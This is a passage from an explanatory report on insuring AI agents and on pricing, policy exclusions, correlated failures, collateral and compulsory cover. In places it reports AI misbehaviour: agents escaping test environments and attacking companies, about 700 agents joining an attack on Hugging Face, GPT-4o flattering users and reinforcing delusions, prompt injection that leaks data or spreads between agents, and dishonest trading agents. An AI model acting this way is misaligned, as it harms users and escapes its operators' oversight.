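On 5,000 logs from real coding agents, the method was much less accurate. Given one failed job and one successful one, it rated the failed job as riskier 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 68% for a neural network trained on the same kind of logs. The paper also reports 55% for the job score R alone. The conversion in step 4 cannot raise that figure because it leaves the order of the jobs unchanged, so the 64% must depend on something the published formula omits.

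The real logs recorded no financial losses, so Xu and colleagues assigned dollar amounts using their own rules. An expert reviewed 300 of these assessments and left 295 unchanged, but the expert started from answers that were already filled in. The expert fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 54% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest.

The paper then tested human review on 1,000 of the real logs. Reviewing the 18.8% of jobs where review seemed worth its cost reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to $3,069. A simpler rule, which stopped every deletion, database change and payment, intervened in 25.7% of jobs and left that average at $5,018. The comparison is biased towards the paper's method because the same formulas choose which jobs to review and calculate how much each review saves.

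Accurate prices were not enough to keep the simulated insurer solvent. With the example's 0.3 charge for severe losses, premiums covered claims and expenses in only 23.8% of simulated portfolios. Raising the charge to 1.0 increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. The shortfall is probably partly because the job score understates risk. Under the formulas that generated the data, a coding job with a true failure chance of 12% would get an estimate of roughly 6%. An insurer would need to correct this bias with real outcomes before using the method. Xu and colleagues present their results as a way to compare policies, not as final insurance rates.

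### Pricing from permissions and tests

A new agent has no logs an insurer could use to judge its risk, so Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, would start with what the operator allows it to do. An agent that drafts payment instructions for a person to approve is a smaller risk than one that sends the money, even if both run on the same model. Zhu therefore treats permissions as more informative than the operator's revenue, a common basis for pricing business insurance.

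Zhu proposes that the insurer collect five kinds of evidence: a list of what the agent does and can change, the strength of its controls, a set of plausible loss scenarios, the cost of similar claims in other types of insurance, and a map of the suppliers that the insurer's customers share. This is a sensible way to begin without a claims history, but Zhu does not test the approach on data or estimate how much any permission given to an agent should add to the premium.

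Trout and colleagues would get the missing failure rates from tests. Their formula, slightly simplified, is:

premium = cost per failure × failures per task × number of tasks × adjustments / (1 − profit margin)

The insurer would run the agent through realistic tasks to estimate how often it fails, and have experts attack it to find out how much damage a failure could do. It would measure use directly, for example by counting the agent's calls to a model. It would adjust the price for the agent's design and safeguards, the industry, and the chance that many customers fail together.

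Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a month, fails once in 1,000 test payments and loses $200 per failure. The expected loss is $2,000 a month. If adjustments add 20% to that and profit is 10% of the premium, the monthly premium is about $2,670.

But one failure in 1,000 tests is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 40,000 to one in 180, so the expected loss could be between $50 and $11,100 a month. Ten failures in 10,000 tests would narrow this to between about $960 and $3,680. Software is easy to test repeatedly, an advantage that car insurers lack. But more tests cannot correct for test tasks that differ from the real work, or for an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

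An insurer could combine the three approaches by setting the first price from permissions and tests, then adjusting it as logs and claims accumulate. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever the operator changed the agent's model, instructions or tools.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* comes partly from people who would profit from this market. Four of them, including the lead author, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which runs a certification standard for agents called AIUC-1. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali or the brokers Aon and Tysers. The report advises insurers to reward certification and predicts that large businesses could buy billions of dollars in cover by 2030. It discloses the connection to AIUC-1 and compares the standard with three others. Still, its forecast deserves more caution than its account of existing policies. Zhu and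 Xu and colleagues work at universities.

### What older policies cover

Most businesses that use AI agents have no insurance written for agents. Any cover they have comes from older policies that never mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues write that silent cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026. That can only be a rough estimate, since they also describe the exposure as invisible.

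Whether an older policy pays depends on how the loss happened. As Zhu explains, cyber insurance usually requires a security breach or a similar event. It may pay if an attacker plants instructions that make an agent leak data, but an agent that uses its own valid login to pay the wrong supplier has not breached security. Technology errors and omissions insurance, a form of professional liability cover, can pay when a firm's faulty software or service costs a client money. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so it is more relevant to robots than to trading agents.

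The operator holds a liability policy, whereas the user buys cover under the Agentic Risk Standard. A liability policy pays only after a user has made a claim against the operator, which would rarely be worth the trouble for a loss of $100.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some of these policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. According to Trout and colleagues, regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*).

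The standard exclusion defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including text and code. The definition fits both simple chatbots and agents that move money, although their risks are very different, so a business could lose cover for both at its next renewal.

Cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing terms apply to AI and adding few exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording in August, shortly after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and attacked companies. QBE said it would still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said it was developing new cover.

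Some insurers were discussing narrower exclusions, including one for failures of a model that many customers share. A more important possibility for everyday trade is that some insurers may decide no cyber event has occurred when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision. For example, a loss could go uncovered if an agent overpays for a dataset and no attacker was involved.

### New policies for AI

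Insurers sell explicit AI cover as a separate policy or as an amendment to an existing one (an endorsement). Trout and colleagues say the highest limits on separate policies are $50 million. That is ample for small purchases between agents, but they think the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much. They also say the products are expensive, in short supply and often narrow in scope.

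| Product | What it pays for | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbell AI Liability Insurance | The business's own losses and claims by others after an "AI Incident" | Not available until January 2027 |
| Coalition's AI endorsements | Claims over faulty AI output, some regulatory penalties and stolen AI use | Depends on the terms of the main policy |
| Armilla's AI liability policy | Damage to others from AI errors or poor performance | Little capacity and few past claims to show how it works |
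| aiSure, from Mosaic and Munich Re | A model's failure to reach an agreed level of performance | The payout may not match the actual loss |
| Vanguard AI, from Chaucer and Armilla | Losses with several causes, divided by rules set in advance | A more complex arrangement |

Cowbell's policy comes closest to covering trade by agents. Its definition of an AI Incident includes cases where an agent exceeds its authority, acts without required approval, produces inaccurate output or is manipulated, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy can cover money the business cannot recover, as well as AI charges an agent runs up by repeating a task in a loop.

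The policy may still leave some bad payments uncovered. Its cover for lost money refers to manipulation, unapproved actions and failures of controls. An agent might have permission to make a payment, stay within all its limits and still misjudge the supplier. That mistake could count as an AI Incident because the agent's output was inaccurate, yet the lost money might not be recoverable under that cover. Such cases will depend on the policy's exact wording, and the launch reports give no coverage limits, prices or exclusions.

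*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes three examples from the company. In one, an agent misreads approvals and pays for duplicate and cancelled orders, and a supplier goes bankrupt before refunding the money. In another, an agent sends customers incorrect quotes while repeatedly launching more agents, and weak spending controls let the charges mount. In the third, a bookkeeping agent files tax returns using outdated rates, and the clients sue the firm to recover their penalties. The policy could therefore cover the kind of tax penalty that users still have to pay themselves under escrow.

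Cowbell sells the policy on a non-admitted basis. In the United States, this generally means that state regulators do not approve the wording and prices in advance, and state guarantee funds do not pay claims if the insurer fails. Buyers therefore have more reason to check the contract and the insurer's finances.

Coalition argues against a separate AI policy. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) describes the endorsements it announced on 2 December. They confirm, for example, that Coalition's technology errors and omissions policy covers a firm whose customer sues because an AI product's performance has deteriorated. They also cover the bill when attackers hijack a company's AI account.

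Putting AI cover inside an existing policy can prevent a dispute over which insurer should pay when an attack and an agent's mistake both contribute to a loss. A separate policy makes it easier to see how much AI losses cost. Vanguard AI is meant to provide both benefits by keeping a separate limit for AI and fixing in advance how a loss will be split between the policies.

Harbor, a San Francisco company that addresses the risks of deploying agents, launched in October with $10 million in funding, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026).

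### What buyers must do to get cover

Insurance is most likely to change an operator's behaviour through its conditions. An insurer could refuse to cover an agent that has no spending cap, or charge less if a person approves large payments.

Cowbell takes some account of these precautions. Bacudo reports that it assesses how well a business can monitor its agents, how much authority they have and what rules govern their use. Businesses that use Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT can see these factors through software connections to Cowbell. But the launch reports do not mention whether Cowbell requires a spending cap, human approval or a test, or how much a better assessment reduces the premium.

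Basic precautions could have prevented losses in two of Cowbell's own examples. Human approval might have stopped the duplicate payments, and a working spending cap would have limited the runaway charges. Covering such losses helps the victims, but if careful operators pay about the same premiums as careless ones, it also gives operators less reason to install those controls, as in the earlier example of the $3 review.

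Researchers have proposed stricter terms. Xu and colleagues would exclude losses from planted instructions unless the operator had carried out specified checks on incoming data. They would have the risk reassessed after a major model upgrade, and let the insurer change or cancel cover if the operator moved a coding agent into financial work without telling the insurer. Zhu would make logs, approval records and model histories part of the contract, since the insurer needs them to establish what caused a loss.

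Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask about rate limits on an agent's actions, ways to undo changes, and how often people override the agent. They also recommend regular attack tests. The AIUC-1 standard already requires an agent to pass performance tests every quarter, but an operator can seek certification without buying insurance.

One safety practice, the "rule of two", would be difficult for a trading agent to follow. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of three powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. An agent that buys from strangers usually needs all three, because it reads sellers' messages, has access to account details and sends money. To enforce the rule, an insurer would have to require the operator to split the work between agents or have a person release each payment. Either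 would make it harder for an attacker to steal money, but human approval would cost more than many small purchases are worth.

Cyber insurance offers some evidence that conditions can work. Insurers give discounts of up to 25% for strong security. In a survey of German businesses that Trout and colleagues cite, cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms, compared with 250% across the economy. But insurers may have accepted firms that were already careful, so the difference does not prove that insurance improved security. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers can improve it.

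There is even less evidence for AI agents. Claims Journal reports that insurers have relatively little claims history for losses caused by AI, and Zhu finds no mature, standardised set of loss data for agents. None of these sources gives a claim rate for insured agents or compares claims before and after operators adopted a spending cap or human approval, so they don't yet show whether such conditions make agents fail less often.

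Insurers could start collecting that evidence by recording which controls each customer uses and whether an agent caused each claim. Zhu warns that if insurers classify the first claims under general categories such as cyber or professional liability, they will lose the information they need to set better prices. That risk is greatest for cover built into older policies, where a mistaken payment by an agent can look like any other business loss.

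## What happens when many agents fail at once?

When an agent loses a customer's money, its insurer pays the claim with premiums from customers who had no loss. This works as long as failures are mostly unrelated. If one faulty update makes thousands of agents fail at once, the claims could exceed everything the insurer owns. Insurers call this accumulation risk. Yuan and colleagues simulated a 300-firm economy without a shock of this kind, so their results don't show whether insurers would survive one.

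### Why pooling works, and when it stops working

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 one-year policies, each with a 2% chance of a $100 claim. It expects 20 claims. This formula shows how far the actual number is likely to stray from 20:

variance of claims = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of policies, p is the chance of a claim on each, and ρ is the correlation between any two policies, which is 0 if their claims are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is roughly the typical distance from the average.

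If an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 2% chance of a claim, and the claims are unrelated, the number of claims has a variance of 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 19.6, and a standard deviation of 4.4. Even a correlation of 0.05 between policies means that a claim on one raises the chance of a claim on any other from 2% to 6.9%. This multiplies the variance by almost 51 and raises the standard deviation to about 32.

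| Policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation, unrelated | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.4 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 14 | 313 |

If claims are unrelated, an insurer that grows from 1,000 to 10,000 policies cuts the standard deviation from 22% of expected claims to 7%. With the correlation, the standard deviation stays near 157% however many policies the insurer sells. Dividing n by the part of the formula in square brackets gives the number of unrelated policies that would spread the risk equally well, which is about 20 for both 1,000 policies and a million.

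The capital an insurer needs also depends on how often bad years happen and how many claims they bring. A correlation of 0.05 can come from a shared fault that strikes once in 20 years, with about 13 claims in an ordinary year and 156 in a bad one. Suppose the insurer wants to be able to pay every claim in 99% of years, and its investors expect a 10% annual return on the capital they provide. The fair premium is $2 in both cases in the table below, which excludes running costs.

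| | Claims to prepare for | Capital needed on top of fair premiums | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated claims | 31 | $1,100 | $2.11 |
| Shared fault once in 20 years | 166 | $14,600 | $3.46 |

The shared fault raises the premium by almost two-thirds, although the average number of claims is the same.

An insurer can also meet a 99% target and still be unprepared for a rare fault. If the fault struck only once in 200 years but caused about 460 claims, the correlation would again be 0.05. The insurer could meet its target with enough money for about 30 claims, but the fault would bankrupt it.

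### What agents have in common

The most obvious link between agents is the model they run on. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A supplier can change the behaviour of all its customers' agents at once. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. A similar change could make thousands of purchasing agents easier to talk into a bad deal.

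Different models also make some of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Better models may therefore fail less often, but their failures may be more likely to coincide.

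In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues measured how strongly models' errors are correlated. They asked small models from four families to choose between a true answer and a common misconception. The average correlation was 0.68 between two copies of the same model and 0.40 between two different models. In a simulated betting market, neither 10 nor 40 copies of one model did better than a single copy. Training on people's preferences between answers seems to be part of the cause, as it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 in a model with 70 billion parameters.

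*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Those figures overstate how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

An insurer shouldn't put any of these numbers into the pooling formula, because they describe models answering the same question, while insured agents mostly do different jobs on different days. The numbers are still some evidence that spreading policies across several suppliers will reduce the correlation by less than an insurer might hope.

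Shared mistakes can also hide losses. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared errors as correct. An AI judge of insurance claims could approve failed work from agents like itself in the same way, and the losses would be discovered only later, perhaps all at once.

Agents can also fail together because they share tools or vendors. Trout and colleagues describe a flaw that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce and could have exposed customer records. Shared faults in conventional software have already caused large losses. Afroze (2026) reports in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide in July 2024.

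Attackers can also reuse a method that works. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that smaller models trained to imitate a large one may inherit its weaknesses, so an attack on the large model could work on all of them. Researchers have demonstrated planted instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent. Trout and colleagues knew of no major loss from such an attack. They add that suppliers fix flaws quickly and that most developers keep a second supplier's model as a backup.

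Finally, agents can influence one another. The evaluation group METR (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though the agents were meant to be isolated from one another.

### How a few dishonest agents can upset a market

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets of 100 to 2,000 agents that traded and exchanged messages for 30 days. Some agents ran a pump-and-dump scheme, talking up an asset to sell it at a higher price. A market counted as collapsed if, on the same day, the false promotion spread widely and disruption to prices or ease of trading passed a set limit.

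Collapses were rare when few agents were dishonest, but became common as the share of dishonest agents rose through a narrow range. The table shows the share at which half of the runs collapsed.

| Agents in the market | Dishonest share | Dishonest agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | About 5 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

Larger markets therefore collapsed at a smaller percentage of dishonest agents, although the number needed to cause a collapse was higher. The same number of dishonest agents did less damage in a larger market.

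In markets of 300 and 1,000 agents, doubling the number of connections between agents lowered the tipping point by 1.7 percentage points, roughly halving it. Making agents more inclined to follow others had no clear effect.

Other schemes had very different tipping points. When the dishonest agents had a large audience, collapses began once their share reached 0.3% to 1%. Placing fake orders caused collapses only at 10% to 15%, and faking trading volume caused none at shares up to 12%.

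These results are weak evidence of how language models behave, because most of the agents followed programmed rules, and the same pattern appeared when all of them did. The exact percentages also depend on limits that Zhang and colleagues chose. But the sudden change matters to an insurer, who could not tell from claims in a market with 1% dishonest agents what would happen at 4%. It also makes screening more valuable. In a market of 1,000 agents with a tipping point near 3%, cutting the dishonest share from 4% to 2% could make a likely collapse unlikely. Every trader would benefit, including those without insurance.

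### How collateral can spread losses

Collateral protects one deal at a time, but it can make a falling market worse. In an example from *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a trader puts up $1,000 to control $10,000 of a digital currency. Once the price falls 9%, the trader has lost $900 and the exchange sells the position to protect itself. The sale may push the price down further and force the exchange to sell other traders' positions, a cycle called a margin spiral. If the price drops 12% before the exchange can sell, the loss is $1,200 and somebody else has to cover the remaining $200.

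Many crypto traders failed at once on 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions in roughly a day, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025). Shortfalls exhausted the exchanges' insurance funds, and several exchanges then closed the positions of traders on the winning side, a last resort called auto-deleveraging. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) calculates that these closures came to about $2.05 billion that day on one exchange, Hyperliquid.

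Hyperliquid publishes every trade, so Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, could check how much of the damage came from a spiral. The calculation uses this formula:

total forced sales = first wave / (1 − λ)

Here λ is the amount of further forced selling that each dollar of forced selling causes. If λ is 0.5, total forced selling is twice the first wave, and as λ approaches 1 the total grows without limit. On Hyperliquid, a first wave of $644 million led to a total of $733 million, so λ was about 0.12 and the spiral added only 14% to the first wave. Most of the selling happened because one piece of news hit thousands of similar bets at once, and 88% of it came in the first 30 minutes.

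Hyperliquid's reserve fund helped keep λ low. In the worst minute, the exchange force-sold $641 million of positions, and the fund absorbed $576 million of them, keeping them off the open market. Garcia Seuma expects spirals to be stronger on exchanges without such a fund. The measurement also leaves out sales on one exchange that pushed down prices on another.

A provider agent's collateral could cause a similar problem if it is held in a token whose price changes. Suppose a platform requires $100 of protection for each job, accepts $150 in tokens, and sells them if their value falls to $110. A 27% drop in the token's price would make the platform sell every such deposit at once. Holding collateral in dollars avoids this, though the operator gives up any gain on the token. Even with dollars, a shared failure would use up many deposits at once, and the providers would need new money before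 taking more work.

Agents that react within seconds could make a spiral stronger. Selling quickly is sensible for one agent whose collateral is at risk, but if 1,000 agents on the same model see the same price and sell within the same few seconds, new buyers have no time to arrive and each sale moves the price more. If that raised λ from 0.12 to 0.6, every $100 of initial forced sales would lead to $250 of sales in total instead of $114. Fast agents could also steady the market by buying when the price falls too far, but only if they have spare money and reach a different conclusion from the sellers. The person responsible for an agent would usually learn about the crash after it was over.

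### Limiting and sharing the risk

An insurer can limit how many of its customers rely on the same model. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example divides its 1,000 policies equally among four models whose faults are unrelated. It would have bad years more often, but a typical bad year would produce about 49 claims instead of 156. The capital it needs would fall from $14,600 to about $6,000.

Zhu recommends such limits for model suppliers, cloud companies and software connectors. Insurers that adopt them have to turn customers away. If three suppliers hold more than 80% of the market, at least one must hold more than a quarter, so an insurer that capped each supplier at 25% couldn't accept customers in the proportions in which they apply. Some operators might also switch to a less reliable model to get cover.

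For now, insurers mostly protect themselves by excluding large failures at a model supplier and keeping coverage limits low. Trout and colleagues call these methods blunt but effective. They work for the insurer, but an exclusion leaves users unprotected when a failure harms most of them at once.

Reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, passes part of the risk to another company. Under a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of the premiums and the claims. Under aggregate excess-of-loss cover, the reinsurer pays once a year's total claims exceed a threshold. Zhu expects insurers of AI agents to use both while they have few past claims to learn from.

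In the example, a reinsurer could pay for the 51st to the 166th claim. The insurer would then need money for only 50 claims, but the reinsurer would expect to pay out a little over $500 a year and would charge more than that. The arrangement makes sense if the reinsurer's other business is unrelated, such as earthquake cover, but it is much less useful if the reinsurer also backs ten other insurers whose customers run on the same model. Reinsurers and insurers can also withdraw after a disaster. Trout and colleagues recall that terrorism cover collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which froze construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in.

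Afroze proposes mutual pools modelled on shipping clubs. British shipowners founded the first club in 1855, after a new law exposed them to liabilities that ordinary insurers would not cover. Each club's members own it, pay into a common fund and must meet safety rules. Twelve clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above $10 million and together buy reinsurance that covers a single claim up to $3.1 billion.

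Under Afroze's plan, AI vendors and the firms that use their products would form separate insurance pools for finance, health care and personnel decisions, and the largest would have to join. Each pool would pay claims up to $50 million, all the pools would share the portion between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. The pools would also investigate failures and help members test their systems, which few small firms can do alone.

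The comparison with shipping doesn't hold when failures have a common cause. One collision at sea rarely causes another, so most club members can help the one with the loss. If a shared model fails, all the members need money at once and can get it only from one another. Organising pools by industry could make this worse, because firms in the same industry often buy the same software. The CrowdStrike update cost 20 times as much as the pools would share.

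Afroze also argues that mutual ownership removes moral hazard because every member pays for a large loss. But in a pool of 1,000 equal members, each pays only a thousandth of any loss it causes, so the pool would have to rely mainly on its safety rules to discourage carelessness.

### Public backstops and circuit breakers

A government or central bank can pay when private insurers cannot. Trout and colleagues think that private markets could cover a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, but that governments would have to pay most of the cost of anything much larger.

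Britain used a public backstop in 2022. Funds that managed pension schemes' investments had borrowed against government bonds, and falling bond prices forced them to sell. They sold £36 billion of bonds in three weeks, and three firms made 70% of the sales, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper explores ‘anatomy’ of gilts crisis*. The Bank of England responded with a temporary offer to buy bonds (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023, *Financial stability buy/sell tools*).

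A government backstop puts public money at risk, and insurers that expect a rescue have less reason to limit their exposure to one model. A government could reduce this effect by charging for the guarantee and making insurers bear the first losses. Private backstops have drawbacks too. Hyperliquid closed the winning positions of traders who had done nothing wrong, and *Autodeleveraging* notes that the total value of open positions there fell by nearly half and did not recover as it did on some rival exchanges.

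Circuit breakers are meant to stop a failure from spreading. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too far, and Trout and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism that would slow down or isolate groups of agents that behave abnormally. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that this mechanism should cut the connections between agents, though the researchers tested the effect of adding connections, not a circuit breaker.

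A halt also blocks honest trade, as the shared loss limit in Mohammadi's simulation did during a sudden rush to buy. It might also interrupt a currency exchange after the agent has spent the user's $100 but before the Canadian dollars arrive, so the rules would have to let agents finish or reverse such jobs. If agents could predict a halt, they might hurry to sell before it began.

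## Should insurance or collateral be required?

The case for requiring insurance or collateral is strongest when an agent handles more of other people's money than its operator could repay. In other industries, compulsory insurance has compensated victims and driven some dangerous firms out of the market, but it has made the remaining firms more careful only where carelessness cost them money. Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a general requirement in force to insure AI agents or post collateral for them, and lawmakers in both are still debating who is liable.

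### The case for a requirement

Operators with few assets have little reason to buy insurance, because they cannot lose more than they own. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) want lawmakers to make insurance compulsory for certain uses of AI. They compare this to compulsory car insurance, which guarantees victims a minimum level of protection. A company might instead have to prove it could pay damages in proportion to the harm its systems could do. Three of the seven authors worked for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or the related Aioi R&D Lab.

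Compulsory insurance could also stop safe customers from leaving the market. For this reason, Afroze would make membership of the proposed mutual pools compulsory. Afroze suggests thresholds of 10,000 AI-made employment decisions a year for an employer and 100,000 credit applications for a vendor.

Compulsory insurance could lead reliable operators to stop trading, since they could no longer drop their cover. In the earlier market, where half the agents are reliable and half are not, few people would pay the average premium of $10.50 on a job that earns a $2 fee. If insurers can tell the two groups apart and charge reliable agents $1 and unreliable ones $20, the requirement removes only the unreliable agents.

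In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) suggest telling agents apart by measuring a model's "agency" from its internal activity, based on how rigid its preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues goals. Regulators would require a minimum level of insurance, and insurers would charge more for high-agency systems in sensitive fields. Boddy and Joseph have not tested the measurements, and agency may be a poor guide to expected losses. They suggest that agents in critical infrastructure should be highly persistent, because persistence makes them reliable. A currency agent that keeps trying until the exchange goes through might also lose less money than one that gives up halfway.

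Supporters of a requirement also expect insurers to inspect businesses that regulators lack the staff or expertise to supervise. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) makes the general case for relying on insurers, who collect data on losses, have their own money at risk and can change their terms faster than a government can change its rules. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity, as Trout and colleagues recount. Two years later, fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, state and local governments almost always adopt such private bodies' model codes as law, partly because insurers price buildings according to them.

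Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) give a more recent example in *AI Governance through Markets*. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, some owners installed new roofs. Others accepted higher deductibles, which lowered their premiums without making the buildings safer. Moreira Tomei and colleagues present insurance as one tool among several and do not claim that market forces alone can protect the public. They also cite the legal scholar Anat Lior, who would extend existing kinds of insurance to AI instead of creating new ones. If insurance were required, an operator could then comply by amending a policy it already has.

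None of these examples depended on a law requiring insurance. They suggest that a strong insurance market helps, and a mandate would help only if it created one.

### The case against

If insurance were required, some operators could buy it only for the certificate. They would choose the cheapest insurer, which might be the one that asks the fewest questions. Suppose an insurer spends $500 testing an operator's agent and helping to fix it, which reduces claims by $100 a month. The insurer gains $700 if the operator stays for a year but loses $200 if the operator leaves for a cheaper rival after three months. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) argue that scholars have generally overestimated how much insurers do to reduce risk.

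Insurers may not be looking closely at AI. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of the participating underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. "Adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", so the gap may be smaller than it looks. A regulator could require every insurer to carry out the same minimum tests, so that none could win customers by skipping them. But the regulator would then need much of the expertise that insurers were supposed to provide.

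Insurers could also refuse to sell coverage. They are adding AI exclusions to older policies, so mandatory insurance could in effect ban agents that no insurer understands. That may be right for an agent with unlimited access to strangers' savings, but it would also stop a small firm with a safe but unusual product. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by accepting a cash deposit or bank guarantee instead of insurance.

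Some harms, such as a breach of privacy or a biased decision, have no agreed price. If the law required cover only for financial losses, operators would have no new reason to prevent these other harms. Afroze proposes that the pools set fixed payments for them. The payment for discrimination by a hiring system, for example, would depend on the seniority of the job and the jurisdiction. A fixed payment makes such a harm insurable, but operators will take too little care if the amount is too low. Other laws would still have to deal with harms that money cannot repair.

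A catastrophe could exceed any policy. The largest standalone AI policies pay up to $50 million. A model law from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, sets the threshold for catastrophic property damage at $1 billion, 20 times as much. Weil and colleagues propose larger punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure. For example, a certain type of failure might usually cost $1 million but cause a $100 billion disaster one time in 1,000. If the developer could pay only $10 billion, the unpaid $90 billion would average $90 million per failure. If courts added that $90 million to the damages after each small failure, the developer would face roughly the full expected cost before any disaster happened. However, a court would have to estimate the one-in-1,000 chance, and nobody has the data to do that well.

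Collateral favours firms that can raise money cheaply, and the size of their advantage depends on how long the deposit stays locked. The table below shows the cost of a $100 deposit for one job.

| Deposit locked for | Firm that borrows at 5% a year | Firm that borrows at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Less than 0.1 cents | 0.2 cents |
| 30 days | 41 cents | $1.64 |

The 30-day deposit would take most of the poorer firm's $2 fee. Quick verdicts almost eliminate the running cost, but a new firm still has to find $100 upfront for each job it has in progress. It could instead pay a surety company to guarantee the money, though the surety would have to trust it first.

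### What happened in other industries

Texas has tried something close to compulsory collateral. In 2001, the state began requiring oil and gas producers to post a bond or similar security, because small firms had been going bankrupt and leaving others to clean up their wells. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that the rule immediately drove about 6% of producers out of the market, mainly small firms with poor environmental records. It also led the small firms that stayed to cause less environmental damage, while most large firms carried on as before. However, a regulator of oil wells has an advantage over an agent marketplace, because a well cannot disappear and return under a new name as an agent can.

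Evidence from underground fuel tanks suggests that charging more to insure higher risks can reduce accidents. American tank owners must show that they can pay for a leak, and many states once ran funds that covered them without charging more for risky tanks. Michigan closed its fund in the 1990s, and owners had to turn to private insurers, which did charge more. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* that this change reduced leaks by more than 20%. Owners needed cover both before and after the change, so the improvement probably came from the pricing rather than the requirement.

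The evidence from car insurance is less encouraging. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) studied American states from 1970 to 1998 in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*. They concluded that wider insurance coverage led to more road deaths, as moral hazard would predict. No-fault laws, which limit a driver's liability for accidents, raised deaths by about 6%. Compulsory insurance still compensates many people who would otherwise get nothing, but the Insurance Research Council estimated that about one American driver in seven was uninsured in 2022, even though almost every state requires insurance and cars can be identified by their number plates.

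Cyber insurance is the closest match in subject matter, but its effect on security is unclear. Moreira Tomei and colleagues say that it encourages firms to strengthen their defences, since insurers can charge more or refuse cover when security is weak, but they give no measurements of this effect. *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (Woods and Moore, 2020) describes market pressures that limit what insurers can demand. Cyber insurance is also mostly voluntary, so its record cannot show what a mandate would do.

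Nuclear power shows how a law can require cover for very large losses. Each American nuclear site must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a reason to care about the others' safety. But the country has fewer than 100 commercial reactors, and a regulator licenses each one. Frontier AI developers are few enough for a similar scheme, but there are too many operators of trading agents.

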